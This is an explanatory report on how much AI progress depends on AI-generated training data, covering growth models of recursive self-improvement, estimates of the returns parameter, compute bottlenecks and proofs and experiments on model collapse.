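# How much AI self-improvement depends on AI-generated data, and how that limits recursive self-improvement

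## The two ways AI can improve AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early account of the idea in 1965. He argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, which he called an "intelligence explosion", according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). Some people use "recursive self-improvement" only for the end point of this process. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it in *When AI builds itself* (2026) for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no such system exists yet.

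The broader sense fits the present better, because AI already contributes to its successors in two ways. It supplies training material for them (the data route) and does some of the research and engineering needed to build them (the research route). How fast AI could improve itself depends partly on how much each route contributes, and on whether the data route can continue once developers have used up what humans have written and built.

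### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network receives a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeats this across the whole body of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained the larger of its two 2026 models, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has had little practice at carrying out tasks.

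Many developers then add a middle stage of training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which documents an open recipe for this stage, puts it at hundreds of billions of tokens in leading coding models. Much of the data is agentic, meaning it records multi-step work with tools, such as finding a bug, editing a file and running the tests.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts at tasks, and a scoring rule determines which attempts to encourage. DeepSeek uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. If a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is 0.25. The update makes the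 two attempts above the average more likely and the six below it less likely. Nobody has to write out a correct solution, but someone or something has to supply the problem and check the answers. A simulated task and its scoring rule are together called an RL environment, and whatever checks the answers is called a verifier.

DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model this way for each field, such as mathematics or coding. It then merges the specialists into one model by distillation, in which the final model writes answers and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the specialists'.

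AI output enters each of these stages. In pretraining, developers try to keep some of it out and add some on purpose. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages from its web text to lower the risk of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train repeatedly on unchecked model output. The makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used a language model to rephrase training text, as Steven Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

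AI output becomes hard to avoid in the later stages of training. Fine-tuning data consists mostly of synthetic chat, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. In RL, the attempts are AI output by definition, and the scores often are too. DeepSeek uses a rule or a test suite to check answers where it can. For work that can't be checked this way, the model grades its own attempts against a rubric, and RL improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a minimal set of human annotations.

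### One example of each route, and a mixed case

Two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI illustrate the two routes. For the data route, *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large pipeline that synthesises agentic data, followed by RL in real and synthetic environments. Other developers do much the same; *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) lists five whose technical reports put synthetic data at the core of agentic RL. In mathematics, the clearest example, a model writes many problems and solutions, a checker throws out the wrong ones, and the rest become training data for the next model. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that this works because checking such an answer is easier than coming up with it.

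Kimi K3, developed a year later, is an example of the research route. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) reports that an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation in the late stages of development. Kernels are the small programs that do a network's arithmetic on a chip, and faster kernels allow more training on the same hardware. This work added nothing to the training data. The report comes from the developer and gives no figure for the time saved, so it shows that the route is in use but gives little indication of how much it contributes.

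Kernel work is only one part of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into four activities: generating and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI could take part in all four. The paper counts making datasets as part of designing experiments, so under this scheme much of the data route falls within the research route.

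The overlap is clearest when AI writes code that builds a training environment. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes one such process. It starts with people's reports of real problems in software projects, each paired with the code change a person wrote to address it. An automated pipeline installs the project and works out how to run its tests. A language model then writes functions that read the test output, whose format varies between programming languages. The pipeline uses this output to pick out tests that fail before the human fix and pass after it, along with tests that should pass both times. A model can then be trained by giving it the broken software and rewarding it for making the tests pass. The process produced over 10,000 of these environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages.

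This data is hard to classify as human-made or AI-generated. People wrote the software, reported the bugs and fixed them. AI wrote part of the code that turned the fixes into exercises, and the model learns from its own attempts at them. A better coding model could presumably also build more environments with fewer mistakes, so progress on the research route would increase the supply of data on the data route.

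Some developers rely on people even less. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), language models write both the tasks that an agent must perform in a synthetic environment and the programs that judge whether it has succeeded, with no manual annotation. The quality of this AI-written code affects what the next model learns, since a faulty judging program can reward failure or punish success. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that judging by code alone sometimes rejected correct work because the environment itself had flaws, while a language model judging alone had no firm evidence of what the agent had changed. Combining the two gave the best training results overall.

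### Data gain or algorithmic gain?

This mixing has led to a dispute over how to classify AI progress. Forecasters usually divide it into growth in computing power and the rest, which they call algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks that name is probably a misnomer. He prefers "software progress", meaning a fall in the training compute that a given capability requires, whether from better algorithms or better data.

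Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should count data as a separate term. Millidge's main example is a comparison of two open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to bigger and better-targeted datasets, which include a lot of synthetic maths and code, but says this is a judgement from experience without detailed evidence. Byrnes also counts synthetic data and distillation as data, separately from improvements to the learning algorithm.

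The objection to classifying gains from synthetic data as data gains is that an algorithm produces the data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games and trained only on games it played against itself. A strict reading of Byrnes's scheme would therefore count its strength as a data gain, even though the designers had found a better procedure that generated the data without anyone having to collect it. Similarly, maths problems with checkable answers did little for RL on language models until researchers had a working method for using them. Millidge half agrees, but adds that RL began to work partly because better data had already produced base models good enough to succeed some of the time, which gave the method successes to reinforce.

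The gain disappears if either the method or the problems are removed, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask what it would take to get a similar gain again. A Go program would need more computing power and perhaps a better procedure, because the rules of the game determine the result of any number of new games. The GLM-5 pipeline would need more human-written software with more human fixes. By that test, self-play in Go behaves like an algorithm and GLM-5's environments behave like data, even though AI contributed to both.

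### What "depends on AI-generated data" can mean

The claim that AI progress depends on AI-generated data needs similar care, because people can mean quite different things by it.

The simplest measure is the *share of material*, the fraction of the training data that AI made. If a developer pretrains a model on 30 trillion tokens of human text and then trains it on 300 billion tokens of AI-written agentic work, AI made about 1% of the total. If we leave out pretraining, the share is 100%, even though the model is the same.

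A *share of gain*, which is harder to measure, is the fraction of the improvement in capability that would vanish if the developer removed the AI-made data. The 1% could matter a great deal by this standard. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that a small share of agentic traces added clear gains on top of natural data. A large volume of AI-made data can also add little, since a thousand paraphrases of one textbook might teach a model little beyond the textbook. The share of gain also depends on what replaces the AI-made data. Removing AI-written solutions without replacing them may greatly reduce the gain, but if the developer pays mathematicians to write new ones, the loss may be mostly financial.

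Another quantity is the *irreplaceable share*, the part of future improvement that no human source could provide. Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a rough marker for it, the human-quality ceiling. This is the best data that developers could easily get from human experts or from things humans have made, such as a specialist's recorded demonstration of how to design an experiment. AI-generated data below the ceiling substitutes for human data, often cheaply, but above it developers have no human data to fall back on.

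The share of gain and the irreplaceable share can differ completely. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that learned to match a larger one and kept 97% of its capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. The saving came from the larger model's outputs, so the share of gain was high. But the irreplaceable share was zero, because the larger model could already do everything the small one learned. For AlphaGo Zero, the irreplaceable share was high, because self-play took it past the best human players, to a level where there were no human games to learn from. Today's language models fall somewhere between these two cases, and even an exact count of AI-generated tokens can't show where.

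### The finite human stock

The irreplaceable share matters most for recursive self-improvement. Patel and Han (2026) compared public training corpora from 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They note that most of these corpora are selections from the same web crawl, so better selection uses up a finite stock. Davidson makes the same point about expert demonstrations and environments that developers build from existing software. All three rely on work people have already done, and none can supply data much better than the best that people have made.

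If AI's gains depend on that stock of human data, self-improvement will slow as the stock runs out unless AI can replace it. The central question is whether AI can produce training material good enough to replace human material, and keep doing so after models surpass the people who produced the original. The answer also affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which self-improvement keeps accelerating through better software on roughly fixed hardware. Those forecasts rely on a returns parameter, which measures how much research effort improves software and which forecasters estimate from past progress. If much of that progress came from human data that developers can use up, the estimates may be too high for the period after the data runs out. Davidson accepts this as a real possibility.

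Informed people disagree about how much it matters. Davidson expects a slowdown but not a halt, partly because it is easier to set a hard problem and verify the answer than to solve it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the past improvement in training data looks like work automated researchers could do, by training on different data and measuring the results. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that much of the data for mastering AI research does not exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run.

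The research route might also ease the shortage of human data without replacing any of it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. A learning algorithm with even part of a teenager's efficiency would learn much more from the remaining human data.

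## Growth models of the feedback loop

A shortage of training data might only slow self-improvement, or it might stop it from ever accelerating, depending on where data enters the feedback loop. Most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion describe that loop with the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, adapted so that AI can do the research.

### Three links in the loop

Better AI supplies more research labour. When a software improvement halves the computing power a model needs to run, a developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's hardware could run 20 million AI researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty in either direction. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens the hardware can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so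 that models produced on one benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. It assumes that an expert-level model needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

More labour produces more research effort, though perhaps not in proportion. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if millions of them share the chips that a few thousand people use today, many may have to wait for results.

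More effort produces better AI, but with diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and a larger workforce duplicates more of its own work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of the whole feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. Each link's strength is measured as an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Suppose a 10% improvement in software supplies 10% more labour, this raises total effort by only 5%, and the extra effort eventually improves software by a further 6%. The next round adds 3.6%, and the gains keep shrinking. If the first 10% had led to a further 12% instead, the next round would add 14.4%, and the gains would keep growing.

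### The growth equation

The standard equation for the last link is:

growth rate of software = c × (research effort)^λ × (software level)^(−β)

The software level measures how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. It doubles when the same result takes half the compute. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort raises the pace of improvement. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ is 1 and raises it by about 50% if λ is 0.6. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of the software level cuts the pace by about 29% for the same effort. The constant c covers everything else that affects the pace.

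With a fixed staff of human researchers, progress in this model slows down for ever, and developers have to keep hiring to hold the pace steady. That changes once AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Doubling the software level now doubles the number of AI researchers, so effort stays proportional to the software level. Replacing effort with k × (software level), where k is another constant, gives:

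growth rate of software = c × k^λ × (software level)^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. This condition is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns parameter. If r equals 1, software grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth slows.

If a developer doubles its research effort once and then holds it there, progress jumps, then slows as improvements get harder. By the time progress has returned to its old pace, the software level has doubled r times. If r is 1.2, one doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings of software, which is enough to more than double the number of AI researchers again.

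### Where a data shortage would act

Chan and colleagues leave data out of this equation for simplicity. The equation can still represent a data shortage through either c or β, but the two choices give very different results.

The shortage of human data would affect c if it made every improvement harder by the same proportion. For example, AI might have to write its own demonstrations from scratch, adding 50% to the work of each step however advanced the software already is. Davidson at Forethought expects the shortage to act roughly this way. The shortage would affect β if each improvement in the data took more work than the one before, which could happen if checking a model's answers became steadily harder as the problems became more advanced.

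If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 and each doubling of the software level takes about 7% less time than the last. Cutting c by a third makes every doubling take 1.5 times as long, but each is still about 7% shorter than the one before. Raising β to 0.65 instead lowers r to 0.92, and each doubling then takes about 3.5% longer than the last. The table starts from a six-month doubling, which is about the current rate for language models according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

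| Illustrative case | r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total | Twenty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 months | 3.2 months | 45 months | 67 months |
| c cut by a third | 1.2 | 9.0 months | 4.8 months | 67 months | 101 months |
| β raised to 0.65 | 0.92 | 6.0 months | 8.2 months | 70 months | 170 months |

Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take almost the same time in the two cases with a data shortage. Someone who knew only that progress had slowed after the human data ran out could not tell which case applied. They would need to time successive doublings to see whether they were getting shorter. Since the doubling time changes by 3.5% or 7% with each doubling, this would take precise measurements over several years.

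### Speed, acceleration and total gain

Arguments about data limits often confuse three things that the equation separates. Speed is how fast software improves at a given moment, and c affects it directly. Acceleration means that this speed is rising, which happens when r is above 1. The total gain is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and the equation includes no such limit. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

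A finite stock of human data limits the total gain from better data selection. If the best possible selection from everything people have written and built would let a developer reach the same capability with an eighth of the compute, better selection can supply at most three doublings of compute efficiency. A large AI workforce might find all three in a few months, and progress would look explosive until better selection had no further gains to offer.

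Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Their example is the efficiency of kernels, the programs that run on a chip. If kernels already use half of the chip's potential, improving them can at most double its output. Other kinds of software improvement aren't so close to a limit, so overall progress can continue through them after the kernels can't be improved further.

Whether the feedback loop can continue after the human data runs out depends on how data combines with everything else. If gains from data and gains from algorithms multiply, the data route stops contributing after its three doublings, but the research route continues. But data might instead be a separate cost that better algorithms don't reduce. Cunningham and colleagues model the general case of two necessary processes whose costs add up, with AI improving only one of them. If this applied to data,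 a new capability might cost 100 units, 50 for making the training data and 50 for the training itself. If AI made training ten times cheaper, the total would fall to 55. Even if training became free, the total would only fall to 50, so a data cost that AI couldn't reduce would limit the overall gain to a factor of two.

AI-generated data removes this cap if AI needs fewer resources to produce the data as its abilities improve. If the same amount of good data continues to require the same resources, more AI researchers can't overcome the cap.

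### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Forethought's 2025 report compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It starts from an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate excludes improvements made after pretraining. The cost of running a model of given ability halved faster, about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. The report uses a halving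 time of six months for both training and running, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

Chan and colleagues' main evidence is a set of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separately for three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21) is entirely above 1.

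Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times faster after roughly 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. This assumes that full automation has already happened, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. If data limits cut c by a constant third, the 17 months would become about 26. To stop the acceleration, data limits would have to raise β from 1.01 to at least 1.40.

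These separate values deserve less trust than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. The timing depends heavily on the separate values because the gap between λ and β determines how quickly the doubling times shorten. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

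Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as well as people in research effort. They assume that software, staff and experiment compute all triple each year, which gives a return of exactly 1. The software estimate is the least certain of the three. Other estimates they list range from 1.5 times a year, for small-scale pretraining alone, to 10 times a year, for all stages of training. If effort still triples each year, these estimates imply a return between 0.37 and 2.1.

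The figure of 10 times a year comes from Ho at Epoch AI, who thinks the slower estimates in earlier work made an intelligence explosion look too unlikely. But Ho also thinks the same work overstated the contribution of research effort, because some algorithms bring large gains only when developers also increase training compute. Overall, Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion possible but less likely than before, and gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software improves 100,000-fold within a year.

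Davidson argues that if software progress would have been half as fast with training compute held constant, then r on fixed hardware is half the measured value, which could by itself prevent an intelligence explosion.

The same arithmetic could apply to human data. If half of the measured growth in software came from making better use of what people had written and built, and nothing replaces that source, only the other half continues and an r of 1.4 becomes 0.7. If AI-made data can replace it and keep improving in response to research effort as human data did, but takes more resources to produce, r stays at 1.4 and only c falls. Treating the loss of human data as a constant handicap therefore assumes that AI can find a replacement that keeps improving.

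Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Counting authors in one subfield misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, and the size and direction of that error depend on how fast those fields were growing. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and from better tools around the model, so the true r may be higher.

### Can AI researchers do without more compute?

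Going from effort proportional to labour to an accelerating loop requires the large assumption that AI researchers can make progress without more chips for experiments. Experiments take up most of developers' research compute. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90% went on experiments and other training of models that the public never used directly.

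The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. If it is well above 1, labour and compute are good substitutes, so researchers with few chips can compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is well below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers are of little use without extra chips. Research effort then approaches a ceiling set by the available compute, however large the AI workforce becomes.

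If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, every doubling of labour raises research effort by the same percentage, which depends on labour's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, doubling the AI workforce while holding compute fixed raises research effort by only about 26%. A one-third share also divides r by three, which would reduce Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. So for a software-only explosion to be possible at their original estimates of r, labour and compute need to be fairly good substitutes.

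In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for compute, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so compute need not hold self-improvement back. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a useful experiment. If researchers can learn what they need only from runs close in size to the largest training runs, experiments will need more compute as the frontier advances, and compute may remain a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that a software-driven explosion isn't possible in that case. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, since they make experiments and frontier training more efficient in the same proportion.

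The dispute is therefore mostly about whether small experiments predict large ones. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the biggest past improvements needed a lot of compute to develop and test. One example is multi-query attention, a technique that reduces a model's memory use. The 2019 tests were mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so the technique's benefits were not obvious until models grew. An AI researcher limited to small experiments might have dropped it.

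According to Josephson, Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer projects now work at the frontier. Josephson answers that "small" no longer means what it did, since a small experiment at a leading developer may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than independent researchers can get. But this partly supports Davidson's case, because leading developers would still have those chips in a software intelligence explosion. If runs of that size are informative enough, the number of researchers thinking about them still matters.

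Ho notes that the argument that training compute is a bottleneck applies less well to progress from better data, and wonders whether building better RL environments alone could cause an intelligence explosion. If developers can judge a new environment by training a modest model in it, AI researchers could improve the data without frontier-scale experiments. Ho adds that gains from data might also depend on scale.

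### Data as an input of its own

Most of these models treat better data as part of better software. Cunningham and colleagues instead treat data as a separate input to a model's capability, alongside software and training compute. The condition for acceleration looks the same as before, but separating out data makes it easier to see how that condition could fail. If algorithms improve and the data does not, each further improvement in algorithms may add less to the model's capability.

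Giving data its own term adds another loop. More capable models bring in more revenue, developers spend some of it on data, and the data makes the next models more capable. This loop can keep running through a software intelligence explosion even if the supply of chips is fixed, as long as people still have something to teach the models. But it would probably be slow, because recruiting experts and recording their work take time.

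Treating data spending separately matters most if r is only slightly above 1. Suppose that data makes up 20% of what developers spend on research, that each input's share of spending reflects its importance, and that the data supply stops growing once AI takes over the research. The other inputs then account for only 80% of the response to effort, so an r of 1.2 falls to 0.96 and the acceleration stops. With a data share of 10%, r falls to 1.08 and the acceleration continues. If r started at 1.9, neither share would come close to stopping it. These shares are again illustrative.

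The real share is unknown. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, apparently mostly from large AI developers, according to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Millidge guesses that spending on data grows three- or fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute but from a much lower base. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of AI developers' total data spending and ask developers to publish theirs.

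Even good figures on data spending would leave out much of AI's contribution to its own training data. When a model writes its own training problems and another model checks the answers, the cost appears in the developer's compute bill. As AI-made data replaces purchased data, payments to suppliers could fall while the amount of useful data rises.

A single figure for data spending would also lump together different kinds of data. Davidson, crediting the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, divides data bottlenecks into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more examples similar to the existing ones, such as extra coding tasks of the same difficulty. Quality means better demonstrations of skills the data already contains. Coverage means demonstrations of skills the data lacks, such as how an analyst builds a financial model step by step when the data contains only finished ones. AI can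 easily produce quantity, but a million more coding tasks would not improve coverage of financial modelling. A growth model would need a separate term for each of the three, and nobody has the figures for them.

### The strength of the loop today

The equation for r assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the software level does the same. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

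Based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, the paper estimates that the actual figure has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of software would raise research effort by about 50%. AI is therefore helping to improve AI, but the increase would have to be 100% for the process to accelerate without more chips or people. The figure has been rising, however, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The estimate is rough, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast has not necessarily doubled the company's research effort.

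Capability is generally hard to represent in these models. Counting AI researchers makes sense if better software means more copies of the same model. But if it means smarter models, the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that effective labour rises in proportion to the software level here too, and call the assumption potentially questionable. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case r is higher than the estimates suggest.

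Data also affects which capabilities accelerate. Only the skills that AI needs for AI research feed back into the loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that these skills could accelerate while others do not, for instance because there is too little data to learn the others from. Even with r above 1, a model could keep finding better algorithms and remain poor at most jobs.

The equation is least reliable for the period when an explosion would be under way. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, but in an explosion it would have to describe software that doubles in months. Taken literally, it allows infinite progress in a finite time. In the worked example with r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 90 months. Real research has steps that extra workers can't shorten. A large training run can take three months or more, about as long as the tenth doubling in that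 example. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the runs or keep improving one model through post-training, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

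## Training on unchecked AI output: proofs and experiments on model collapse

If human data runs short, the easiest replacement to produce is a model's own unchecked output. Training successive generations of models on such output risks model collapse, which researchers have studied with proofs and experiments.

### How the errors build up

A language model is a probability distribution over text, estimated from a finite sample. If a developer trains a second model on a dataset generated by the first, rare words can be lost by chance. Even if the first model matches the original word frequencies exactly, a word that occurs once in a large dataset has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a generated dataset of the same size. A second model that copies the frequencies in its training data then gives the missing word a probability of zero, and no later model trained the same way can recover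 it.

Common words are much less likely to vanish than rare ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives formulas which imply that a word that occurred once has about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations, while a word that occurred 100 times has only about a 14% chance of vanishing within 100 generations.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), the best-known paper on the subject, describes two more kinds of error in real models. The model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Training may also fail to find the model's best possible fit. Each generation inherits the earlier errors and adds its own. The paper calls the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse,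 the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

### A worked example

Take a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Draw 100 numbers from it and calculate their mean and variance. Then draw 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with those values, and repeat. Suresh and colleagues give the exact rule for the variance:

new variance = old variance × X / 99

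Here X is a random number from a chi-squared distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, whose mean is 99. The variance is therefore multiplied by a factor that averages 1 and typically differs from 1 by about 14%.

A rise and a fall of the same percentage don't cancel out. A 14% rise followed by a 14% fall leaves 98% of the original variance, so in a typical run the variance shrinks by about 1% per generation.

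| Generations | Median variance | Range of the middle 80% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.51 to 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.06 to 2.3 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.0001 to 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0000001 to 0.013 |

Extreme values disappear first. At the start, about 1 draw in 370 lies more than 3 away from the centre. Once the variance has fallen to 0.36, fewer than one in a million would, if the centre hadn't moved. But the centre drifts, because each new mean differs from the previous one by about a tenth of a standard deviation and nothing corrects the error.

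Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the median variance takes about 10,000 generations to reach 0.36, compared with 100 before. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for a model that only copies frequencies, and concludes that with as much text as the web contains, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to damage a large model much within a few generations. If a large model deteriorates quickly, the more likely cause is imperfect training or the way it generates text.

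### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. They trained the next generation on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

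The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced the original model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original data, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the deterioration was minor.

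The team generated text with beam search, which probably made matters worse because it looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual wording. The test also covered only one small model. Schaeffer and colleagues add that in the 2023 version of the paper, perplexity rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition, and they found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require error to grow without limit, while others count any increase.

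### Adding AI-generated data instead of replacing human data

In the main experiment, each generation discarded all earlier data, which a real developer has no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all earlier data and adding each model's output to it. They pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones.

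The extra data alone doesn't explain the difference. In a control experiment, the team replaced the old stories but generated enough new ones to match the size of the growing dataset. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data in this experiment, so the models seem to have benefited from keeping a fixed reference set, whether or not humans wrote it.

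The protection was weaker for images. In a variational autoencoder (a type of image model) trained on photographs of faces, error kept rising even when the data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in major ways but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after ten generations the error is ten times that of the first model. With accumulation, the batch from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the dataset, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The total after *n* generations is then:

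error = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

After ten generations this is 1.55 times the first model's error, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times.

But an upper limit on error does not guarantee improvement. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study accumulation with normal distributions. If no new real data arrives, the expected squared error of the estimated mean never falls below the first model's, however long the loop runs, and never exceeds twice that level. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating AI-generated data can even produce a worse model than training on the real data alone.

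### How much real data is enough?

Turgeman and Tirer then let each batch include some new real data, mixed with AI-generated data and not marked as real, much as it would be on the web. They multiply the real share of each new batch by the batch's share of the pool so far, and add up the results over all generations. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if this sum grows without limit. When batches are equal in size, any fixed real share is enough, even 1%. The real share can also fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. One over the logarithm of the generation number is slow enough, but one over the square root of the generation number is too fast.

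Convergence can take an enormous amount of data, though. Halving the squared error takes about twice as much data if less than half of each batch is AI-generated, but 32 times as much at 90% and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. In the growth equation from the previous section, a minority of unlabelled AI-generated data acts like a lower c, because it multiplies the data needed for every step by a constant factor. A majority acts more like a higher β, because the difficulty of each further improvement rises faster. A developer could avoid this by identifying and removing the AI-generated samples, if that were possible. In a dataset of a million samples, of which 90% to 95% are AI-generated, this would raise the effective number of real samples about a thousandfold.

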